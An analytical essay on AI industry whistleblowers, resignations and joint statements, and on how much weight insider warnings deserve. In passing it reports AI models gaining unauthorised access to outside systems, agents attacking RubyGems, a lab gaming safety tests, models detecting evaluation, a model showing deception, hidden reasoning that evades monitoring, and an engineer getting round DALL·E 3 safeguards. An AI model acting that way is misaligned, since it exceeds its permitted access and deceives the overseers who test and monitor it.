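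Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram that September. The complaints to the SEC do not seem to have led to a penalty. Haugen spoke to legislators working on the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, so she may have influenced the final texts. AIWI says that her testimony directly shaped both laws, but this probably overstates her influence, because the European Commission had proposed its law in December 2020 and the British government had published a draft in May 2021, both before the first article appeared.

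### Shane Jones at Microsoft

Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, used his own name and tried almost every recipient available. His complaint concerned DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator, and Copilot Designer, the Microsoft product that used it. Jones (2024), in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, sets out what he did:

- **Early December 2023:** He found a way round some of DALL·E 3's safeguards and told Microsoft, which instructed him to report it to OpenAI. He did.
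- **14 December:** He posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3. His manager told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded its removal. Jones deleted it and says he never received an explanation.
- **30 January 2024:** He wrote to two senators, a member of the House and Washington State's attorney general. He later met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.
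- **14 February:** He posted a detailed warning on an internal Microsoft forum, where it got more than 70,000 views.
- **6 March:** He wrote to the FTC and to a committee of Microsoft's board.

Jones reported that harmless requests could produce harmful pictures. When he typed only "car accident", Copilot Designer generated an image of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car. He had asked Microsoft to withdraw the product, and then at least to add warnings and change its Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". He wrote that the company had done none of these things.

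He also said that Microsoft staff could send such reports to an email address that reached five people, but they got no tracking number or promised response time. He added that a senior leader on Copilot Designer had told him that complaints sent there about the product were not forwarded to its team.

Jones found the problems through his own research on a product that was already public, so other people could check his claims about the pictures by entering the same prompts. His inside knowledge was mostly about Microsoft's response. Outsiders can't check an engineer's concerns about an unreleased model as easily.

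O'Brien (2024) reports in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* that Microsoft told the Associated Press it appreciated Jones's testing and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels". The FTC confirmed that it had received his letter and declined to say more. No FTC action against the product seems to have become public.

Two days after the letters, CNBC reported that Microsoft had begun blocking some of the prompts Jones had complained about. Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer, but AIWI says the company has since updated some safety features. The timing suggests that publicity achieved more in two days than internal reports had in three months. Jones's warnings may also have carried more weight by then, because in January people had reportedly used Microsoft's tool to make fake explicit images of Taylor Swift.

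### The warnings about testing at OpenAI

Unlike Jones, the two OpenAI employees stayed anonymous and made claims that outsiders could not check. They told the Times that staff had raised concerns for months about how OpenAI tested its models, including that it did too little monitoring, and that the company had dismissed these concerns or acted too slowly.

In the Times article, as carried by the Indian newspaper DT Next, named security researchers outside OpenAI described similar treatment. In July 2026 researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's head of security wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation said that his team's report of a serious flaw made no progress until he contacted friends at the company.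 These accounts make the employees' story more believable, but they are little evidence of whether OpenAI monitored its model tests properly.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. He said it had slowed some AI development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The article does not quote him denying that the exchange took place. The Times disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to examine the newspaper's evidence closely.

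The article's effects are hard to tell because OpenAI had already announced a pause in training its most advanced models the week before, and had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra the day before. The clearest effect was in Congress, where Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI to keep the pause until independent oversight existed.

Later evidence gave the employees' warning some support. On 29 October OpenAI said that when it replayed the Hugging Face incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Better monitoring might have given staff time to intervene. But the people who built the new monitors probably knew what the breach looked like, and the employees may have been asking for something different.

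Reuters followed in November with an account from five unnamed people, which NDTV carried as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. They said OpenAI staff had been warning leaders and the board about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. According to the account, anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many unrelated projects. Three of the five said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its sandboxes.

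OpenAI told Reuters that it now reviews those tools regularly and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted code repositories. According to one source, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August, before either article was published, so the Hugging Face break-in is a likelier cause than the press. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI published a post about its next "internal security sprint". The request may at least have affected the post's timing.

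### AIWI's collection of cases

By March 2026, AIWI had published 22 cases from seven companies, 6 with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. It searched for every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies, found more than 70, and focused on those about AI safety or frontier developers.

Four of the six named cases are Haugen, Jones, Krupski, and Kokotajlo with the signatories of the Right to Warn letter. The other two are former Google researchers Jack Poulson, who resigned over a censored search engine for China, and Timnit Gebru, who lost her job after executives blocked her research on the risks of language models.

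Reporters published the 16 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists seven about OpenAI, six about xAI, two about Meta and one about Anthropic, although AIWI's summary gives OpenAI six and xAI five. The subjects include child sexual abuse material, military contracts and delays in building data centres. Some stories had a single source, while more than 30 current and former workers spoke about abuse material at xAI. At least four stories relied largely on people outside the AI companies, such as Pentagon officials and nonprofit heads, so AIWI uses "insider" loosely.

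Two of these cases had very different results. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a 200-page internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was real and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. In April 2025, eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its main models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reports a cut from months to days. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. Meta had to answer for text that reporters could quote, while OpenAI could respond to the accounts of former and current testers with a general statement. Harm to children also alarms officials more readily than shortened safety tests do.

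AIWI says that the named whistleblowers tried internal channels first. Its case list supports this for four of the six, but shows Haugen and the Kokotajlo group going only to outside recipients. AIWI gives no such count for the anonymous cases. It is fair to say that the named whistleblowers usually tried internal channels first, which fits what reporters and the SEC have found elsewhere, but six is too few to establish a rate.

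AIWI worked from public sources and did not contact the companies, so the collection may repeat mistakes that they could have corrected. AIWI asked the whistleblowers for comments, but not all replied.

AIWI also found that every named case had some effect on the company, but it counts public scrutiny as an effect, and any case it could find in the news had already received some. Its collection would not include a tip that a reporter couldn't confirm or that an agency filed without acting on it. Some of the effects may also be coincidences. For example, French police raided xAI's offices within days of a Washington Post story about its chatbot, but police normally need longer than that to prepare a raid.

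### What disclosures can cost

A leak can increase the danger it warns about. The public learned from The Information's article on OpenAI's Astra model about a technique that hid more of the model's thinking, and rival developers learned that the technique seemed to work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the article "confused" but worried about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor, according to Hindustan Times.

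Some disclosures protect the source so well that nobody can check them. In 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report commissioned by the US State Department, for which it had spoken to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, someone with direct knowledge of one lab judged that it was gaming its safety tests. Because Gladstone named neither the person nor the lab, no company had to answer this serious accusation, and honest companies fell under the same suspicion as the one accused. The staff were cautious because many feared they would lose influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly.

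Companies also respond to leaks by becoming more secretive internally. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* reports that OpenAI was advertising for an "insider risk investigator" by January 2024. A former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", and that they could never really tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through. Leaks are only one reason for such secrecy. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing AI secrets for China, and OpenAI's own staff had complained for years that too many people could see sensitive work.

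Restricting access is a sensible security measure, but it leaves fewer employees able to notice a problem and makes those who report one easier to identify. A company would struggle to find out which of 400 people with access to a test result described it to a reporter, but if only 12 had access, it could question all of them in a day.

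## Public resignations and joint statements by staff

Employees can also warn the public under their own names. If they disclose nothing confidential, they don't need to stay anonymous to avoid a leak inquiry. Since 2024, staff at AI companies have mostly done this by signing joint statements or by resigning and explaining why. These warnings have mostly contained judgements about danger rather than new evidence of it, so their effect has depended on who made them and what they asked for.

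### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI promised former employees that it would not cancel their shares, 13 people published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of a frontier developer to sign by name. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

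The signatories argued that staff were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account. Companies had only weak duties to share what they knew about risks with governments, and none to share it with anyone else. The letter set out four principles for companies to adopt. By late 2026, the results were mixed.

| What the signatories asked of companies | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
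| Do not ban criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding vested equity | OpenAI had released most former staff from such promises before the letter appeared. Meta enforced one against Sarah Wynn-Williams in 2025. |
| Provide a verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI and Anthropic run anonymous lines, but company staff handle the reports. California's SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel. |
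| Let staff raise concerns with the public and others, as long as they protect trade secrets | OpenAI and Anthropic let staff go to authorities. Some staff criticise their employers publicly, but OpenAI's October dismissals left the limits unclear. |
| Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risk after other routes have failed | OpenAI counts leaks to the media as misconduct. Google DeepMind has described some protection, but outsiders can't read its policy. |

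The fourth principle was the most radical. In return, the signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should use it before going public. Neither of the two published company policies seems to let staff report anonymously to an independent expert body, so the signatories could fairly say that companies have not yet met this condition.

The letter probably did little to bring about the progress on the first two principles, since OpenAI had backed down on equity and opened its anonymous hotline before the letter appeared. By then the company also had a new Safety and Security Committee, as The Decoder noted, although Sam Altman sat on it. The letter has been more useful as a test of company policies, because its demands are specific enough for anyone to check which ones a policy omits.

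### Pacing the Frontier

Two years later, staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a much less confrontational statement, and many of their bosses signed it too. The list grew from about 1,130 names to 1,171 by 29 July 2026, and later to 1,386. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

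The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people could understand or control the results. Society might need more time, but each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore addressed their one request, for tools to pace AI development, to a government.

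Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) points out that companies that agreed among themselves to hold back could face an antitrust case. This gives rivals a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to want a government involved. Benton thinks that engineers can build the mechanisms for pacing AI, but that political will and legal cover are missing.

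The statement did not specify how capable models would have to be before anyone slowed down, who would decide, how long a slowdown would last, or what would happen if a country refused. The signatories did not say what they would do if the government ignored them.

The vague wording let people with different views sign. In personal comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that nobody was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, even before the government got involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, writing as a foreign national, thought it vital that the United States back the effort. Zhao called for responsible and thoughtful development and did not mention slowing down. These comments are compatible, but these signers could easily disagree about any particular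 plan.

Adding details to *Pacing the Frontier* would have reduced the number of signatories. If three added details had each independently put off 30% of the 1,386 eventual signatories, about 475 would have remained (1,386 × 0.7³). But without those details, it is hard to tell when anyone has met the request. A government could claim to have done so by funding a small research programme, and a company whose chief executive signed did not have to change anything. *Pacing the Frontier* had about a hundred times as many signatories as the Right to Warn letter, but it would be much harder to judge a company's conduct against it.

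The executives' names had a similar drawback. They made the statement hard to dismiss as the work of a few disgruntled employees, and probably reassured junior staff who wanted to sign. But an engineer who signs alongside the chief executive takes little risk, so the engineer's signature is weaker evidence of conviction than Nanda's was in 2024.

Executives took up the statement's language. In September Altman said the industry needed to "pace the frontier", according to Newsbricks' *Anthropic CEO backs AI safety, urges industry to slow down*. Opponents of a slowdown cited competition with China. President Trump warned that freezing the development of frontier models could give China an edge, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. Other critics thought the companies were asking for too little. Geoffrey Irving argued that any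 company could stop on its own, a point that applies most strongly to the signatories who run companies.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Most of the prominent researchers who had left with public warnings had worked on safety, whereas Coxon had helped make the models more capable.

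Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that is far more capable than people and can build its own successors. He thought the Hugging Face break-in had made agreements between American companies more feasible, but that preventing a global race might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on improving models. He finished by asking other researchers whether they wanted to stay quiet or call for different conditions.

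No single discovery made him leave. He told TIME that progress was obviously speeding up and was not under control. The interview also appeared in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. At a minimum, he wanted the leading companies to agree not to speed up the use of powerful internal models to develop new ones.

He wrote that the people building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear privately. He said that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

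Coxon published no messages or minutes to support any of this, and he did not name the executives. People rarely write down their private fears, so the lack of documents doesn't make him wrong, but outsiders have to rely on his judgement of his colleagues. His account of Anthropic has better support than his account of OpenAI, because several people who had worked with him at Anthropic confirmed it. He told TIME that OpenAI was more guarded, partly because so much leaked there, and that this made its executives' true views harder to discern. He also said OpenAI had many more people who were there only for the money or had not really thought about the stakes, which is hard to reconcile with his general claim about "the people building AI".

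Some of what Coxon described was already public. Altman and Amodei had both signed a statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Coxon told TIME that people only had to look at what the chief executives had said publicly. His claim that senior people were more frightened than they let on was new, but it is also the hardest part of his account to check.

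Coxon also did not report a particular act of misconduct. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. His charge that neither company was acting responsibly was therefore about their decision to race at all. He disclosed almost nothing that an investigator could compare with a company's records, though he did warn of danger and Axios calls him a whistleblower.

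Coxon could answer the suspicion that he was talking up the technology for money. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but the slowdown he wants would probably reduce its value. Fortune (2026) praised him for giving up the Anthropic shares but said his message was less valuable than it could have been because its main call to action was addressed to other AI researchers. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called the message "sanctimonious doomer posting".

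### Replies from Hubinger, Amodei and Huang

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks agreed that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

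Hubinger's estimate differs slightly from Coxon's claim because it covers the decade to September 2036, while Coxon had written about the end of the current decade. Financial Express' *I resigned from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Hubinger also said he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Someone who saw only the 10% figure could easily have thought it described the risk from the products Anthropic was selling.

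Amodei said he agreed with Coxon's concerns "much more than" he disagreed with them. He also said that Coxon had not specifically criticised Anthropic, although Coxon's post had accused both companies of irresponsibility. Amodei preferred to discuss which decisions would reduce the danger rather than assign a probability to catastrophe. He wanted capabilities to improve more slowly, but warned that slowing too much could let less responsible companies or governments take the lead. Coxon had said this belief kept Anthropic in the race, so Amodei's answer partly confirmed his account.

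Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the warning. He told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, that such predictions were "not grounded in science" and that scaring people was irresponsible. He saw no need for new rules, because existing laws on product liability and unauthorised entry already applied to AI companies. He also questioned the motives of AI leaders who spread such warnings, in an interview covered by *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026).

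Huang is right that nobody can calculate the risk of extinction from past data, but that undermines his 0% figure as much as Hubinger's 10%. Huang's figure requires certainty, while Coxon had claimed only that catastrophe was possible. Motives don't show who is right. Demand for AI chips has raised Nvidia's value to $5.3 trillion, and a slowdown could hurt its sales. When CBS News asked why Americans should trust him, Huang said that Nvidia's success also depended on safe products.

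### What followed Coxon's warning

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the day after he resigned. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million in 48 hours, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). One person can view a post several times, so these figures don't show how many people saw each post. Even so, Coxon reached a much larger audience with much the same message, although Leike had been far more senior than Coxon.

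Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to timing. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so many people were already hostile to the industry by September. The Hugging Face break-in in July had probably made loss of control easier to imagine. Luck may have mattered too. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a belief that seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma.

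Politicians responded quickly. Within about 48 hours, Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

It is much harder to say what the resignation changed, because so much else happened in the same few weeks:

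- **6 September:** Pachocki called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention in a blog post, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*.
- **8 September:** Coxon resigned. On the same day OpenAI announced that its most advanced model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.
- **9 September:** Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January, the fourth such case it had found.
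- **11 September:** Researchers disclosed that OpenAI agents had attacked the software repository RubyGems in May. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, describes both this incident and Anthropic's.
- **17 September:** OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models.
- **28 September:** OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

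CBS News credits Coxon's remarks with prompting the calls by Amodei, Altman and others to slow development. The remarks may have hastened those calls, but Pachocki had made his two days before Coxon resigned, and Amodei had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. The newly disclosed incidents would have put pressure on executives even if Coxon had not resigned.

The effect of Coxon's resignation is best documented in what other people said. Benton had planned to explain his own departure at some point, and writes that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more that week. Hubinger, Amodei and Huang all responded directly to Coxon. Nobody has shown that Coxon changed a law or a decision about a model. Polls showed no clear jump in public concern, OpenAI cancelled Astra after poor test results, and the White House accord on outside evaluators at the end of September could have had several causes.

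### David Robinson's departure from OpenAI

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had a more specific complaint about how the company worked. He announced in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October that he had resigned. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases and helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework.

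Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, finds out what goes wrong and then strengthens the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that they grow more serious as models become more capable. He wanted AI developers to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slower planning. Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds* quotes him on the two changes he considered urgent. He said AI companies should draw more on safety expertise from other fields and that, before building significantly more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

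This criticism is more useful to a legislator than Coxon's post because it identifies a practice that a company could change. Robinson also cited incidents that OpenAI had already acknowledged, so readers could check the facts and judge whether they supported his conclusion. His broader complaint, that OpenAI has a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, is harder to verify. It resembles Coxon's description of people who had not absorbed the stakes, but two people who left in protest are not a fair sample of the staff.

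OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and monitoring its models more closely, and that it paused training or held back models when necessary. Five days before the essay appeared, for example, it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly on alignment tests and showed more deception. The cancellation suggests that the safety tests could stop a release, but it also fits Robinson's complaint, since the company had planned to release the model and found the problem late.

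Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said speaking out was his decision alone. One person taking on a company with its own press office has an ordinary reason to want help, though some readers will trust him less for hiring the firm.

### Leaving or staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more likely to complain first. Coxon and Robinson chose exit and then used their freedom to speak. Hubinger used voice when he publicly agreed with Coxon while still working at Anthropic.

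Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its most determined critics. If the most worried researchers left an AI company, those who stayed might also be less able to recognise a dangerous launch.

Complaints carry more weight when managers believe that people might leave. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the directors who had dismissed Altman resigned, and Altman returned within days. *Pacing the Frontier* had more signatories, but they were spread across several companies and made no threats.

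Hirschman also thought exit worked differently when the harm was public. A parent who moves a child out of a bad state school still lives in a town where most children go to it. Similarly, Coxon can stop working on superintelligence but can't escape the consequences if Anthropic builds it. This gives people a reason to stay and fight, but Hirschman saw that it could also become an excuse for staying. The more dangerous an organisation is, the more important it seems to keep a sensible person inside. His example was American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Their superiors could tolerate them as official dissenters because they knew in advance what the officials would say and discounted it.

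*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) appeared a month after Coxon's resignation. Bengio, whose work helped create modern AI, had endorsed the Right to Warn letter two years earlier. He now argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He did not expect governments to regulate in time, and he rejected the argument that a company must win because China or an American rival would be worse, since he thought none of them was prepared to build AI safely.

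Bengio's most persuasive argument comes from his own career. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to continue the work he loved, and he suggests that others may be doing the same. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that it and similar groups need people. LawZero has more than $200 million in commitments from Canada and Germany, so he is offering people who leave a funded place to work.

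He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. Nanda makes the individual case most clearly, saying he stays at Google DeepMind because his work there directly reduces the risk. If a safety researcher quits, the company may hire someone less worried, or no one at all, and may release the model anyway. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best recent evidence for staying, because people inside OpenAI tested the model before release and the company then dropped it. Outsiders would have needed OpenAI's permission to test it.

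Whether leaving helps probably depends on the job. The race may slow slightly when a pretraining researcher like Coxon quits, because the company loses someone who was making its models more capable. If a safety researcher quits, the company may build the same model and test it less well. Bengio addresses people who prioritise safety, and many of them have jobs where leaving does the least to slow development. His argument is stronger if many people leave at once, or if a company uses its safety team mainly to reassure the public.

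A weakness in the case for staying is that almost anything can seem to confirm it. An employee could take a delayed launch as a sign that their influence worked, and a launch that goes ahead as a sign that the company needs careful people more than ever. They could guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them leave, such as the release of a model that had failed its alignment tests, and telling someone outside the company what they decided.

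Staying also achieves less if people stop objecting. Coxon told TIME that many of his colleagues shared his concerns but had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Benton describes safety staff who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop working, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

Benton left Anthropic for METR, hoping to make the companies' progress and risks visible to the public. Former employees' knowledge goes out of date quickly when companies train new models every few months, but an outside evaluator can keep seeing internal evidence as long as the companies allow it.

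## How much an insider's warning counts as evidence

In interviews after he left Anthropic, Jacob Coxon said that current models can detect when someone is testing them. He also said that they are not intelligent enough to cause human extinction, but that things could already be out of control by the end of 2027. An outsider has reason to trust some of these claims more than others.

Inside access helps most with factual claims that staff can check in logs outsiders don't have. For example, Coxon told Axios that models' ability to tell a test from ordinary use was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", and someone with the logs could count how often this happens.

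Whether current models could cause extinction is a matter of expert judgement. Coxon told CNN that the worst they could do was perhaps hack into something and damage infrastructure, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He had spent three years training such models, so his view of their abilities deserves more weight than a layperson's. But the answer also depends on how well power grids and governments would cope with an attack, and people don't learn that by training models.

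His remark about 2027 is a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that AI companies have early training data on future models months in advance. That data helps them predict next spring's model much more than it helps them predict whether humanity will survive the next decade.

Coxon also said that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". He was well placed to hear what they believed, and his report could be accurate even if their belief is wrong.

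### One resignation and ten

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false

You multiply your earlier odds by the ratio, so evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that something is badly wrong at the AI companies has odds of 1 to 9. Evidence with a ratio of 3 would change those odds to 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance.

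To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the frontier companies have 15,000 staff in total. In a calm year, when nothing is unusually wrong, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of resigning with a public warning. In a troubled year, each is ten times as likely to do so.

With 15,000 employees, the chance that nobody resigns in alarm in a calm year is 0.9999 to the power of 15,000, or about 22%, so the chance of at least one such resignation is 78%. In a troubled year, that chance is almost 100%. The likelihood ratio is 100 ÷ 78, or about 1.3, so news that somebody has resigned in alarm should raise our reader's estimate only from 10% to about 12.5%.

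A calm year produces 1.5 resignations on average and a troubled year 15. If people decide independently, the chance of exactly ten resignations is about 5% in a troubled year and about 1 in 280,000 in a calm one, so ten resignations would be about 13,700 times as likely in a troubled year.

Low counts are evidence too. Under these assumptions, exactly five resignations in a year would favour calm by about 7 to 1, and at least six would be needed to favour trouble. A reader therefore needs to know the year's total and the normal rate, but nobody has published either for AI companies. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement since 2023. This count can't go straight into the formula, because it mixes individual departures with a letter signed by more than 1,100 people, and nobody knows how many such events would occur in a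 calm period.

### Why ten warnings are not ten separate pieces of evidence

The ratio of 13,700 to 1 is so large because ten unconnected people would almost never resign in the same calm year. It is much smaller if they might influence each other. Suppose that every year, whether or not anything is wrong, there is a 1% chance that a frightening essay circulates and ten friends resign together. The chance of ten resignations is then about 1% in a calm year and 5.8% in a troubled one, so the ratio falls from 13,700 to about 6.

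People who warn about AI often know each other. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that three of the six members of Coxon's British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad later worked for AI labs. One was Joe Benton, who left Anthropic shortly before Coxon did. Coxon told the paper that while at OpenAI he had paid attention when safety staff such as Daniel Kokotajlo left. He says he decided on his own to leave the industry, but he then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, and they quickly spread his statements.

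Treating Kokotajlo, Benton and Coxon as three independent observers counts some of the same evidence more than once. Such overlap is not a sign of wrongdoing in a small field. Colleagues can also make the same mistake without any social pressure, for instance if they all read the same test log and the test had a bug. Warnings from people at different companies, who saw different models and started with different views, would count for more.

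Signatures should also count for less as evidence, because people with different views signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he thought a planned approach was better than panicking in a crisis.

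### Who joins a safety team

People who already fear AI are more likely to apply for a job making it safe. This makes their later warnings less informative, because they might have spoken out whatever they found. Suppose a safety researcher who was already alarmed when they joined has a 60% chance of speaking out if the tests go badly and a 40% chance if they go well. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5. A product engineer who had never thought about extinction might have a 5% chance of speaking out in the bad case and 0.5% in the good one. That ratio is 10, so the engineer's warning would be stronger evidence for an outsider, although it is much less likely to happen.

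Coxon is somewhere between the two. As a schoolboy he read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI, so his fear did not begin at work. But his former colleague Will DePue described him to Hindustan Times as a "normal researcher". A friend had once warned him that pretraining could be dangerous, but failed to talk him out of it. Coxon had assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. Something changed his mind during those three years, which makes his warning more informative than one from someone who had expected disaster all along. It would be useful to ask every insider what they believed before they had access, and what they saw that changed it.

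Selection also works in the other direction. People who think building superintelligence is unforgivable mostly don't apply to AI companies, and some employees who come to think so leave. Those who stay are probably more comfortable with the work than the full group of people who have seen the evidence.

### What giving up money shows

A costly signal is an action that would be too expensive for someone insincere to take. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise OpenAI, and Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have owned any of its shares. Coxon told Axios he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Someone only pretending to be afraid would be very unlikely to make either choice.

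This is strong evidence that the two men believe what they say, but only indirect evidence that they are right. People who sold their homes because they expected the world to end on a particular date were sincere but wrong. Making a sacrifice to give a warning suggests that a person isn't lying, but it doesn't change how likely they are to be honestly mistaken.

Quitting can also be less of a sacrifice than it looks. An experienced AI researcher can usually find another well-paid job, and any attention the resignation gets is useful to someone who wants to change policy. Staying doesn't show that a person is unconcerned, either. An employee with children and a work visa might be just as frightened as Coxon but unable to give up the job.

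### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many critics think AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that while tobacco companies responded to unfavourable science by calling for more research, the AI industry floods the debate with possible future risks. The linguist Emily Bender sees the warnings as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" that distracts from environmental damage and exploited workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). When Evan Hubinger publicly backed Coxon, Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw his post as either a terrible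 blunder or calculated fear marketing.

Not every AI company uses fear to sell AI, though one would expect them all to if it worked. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more "hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence showing up. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, puts the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero.

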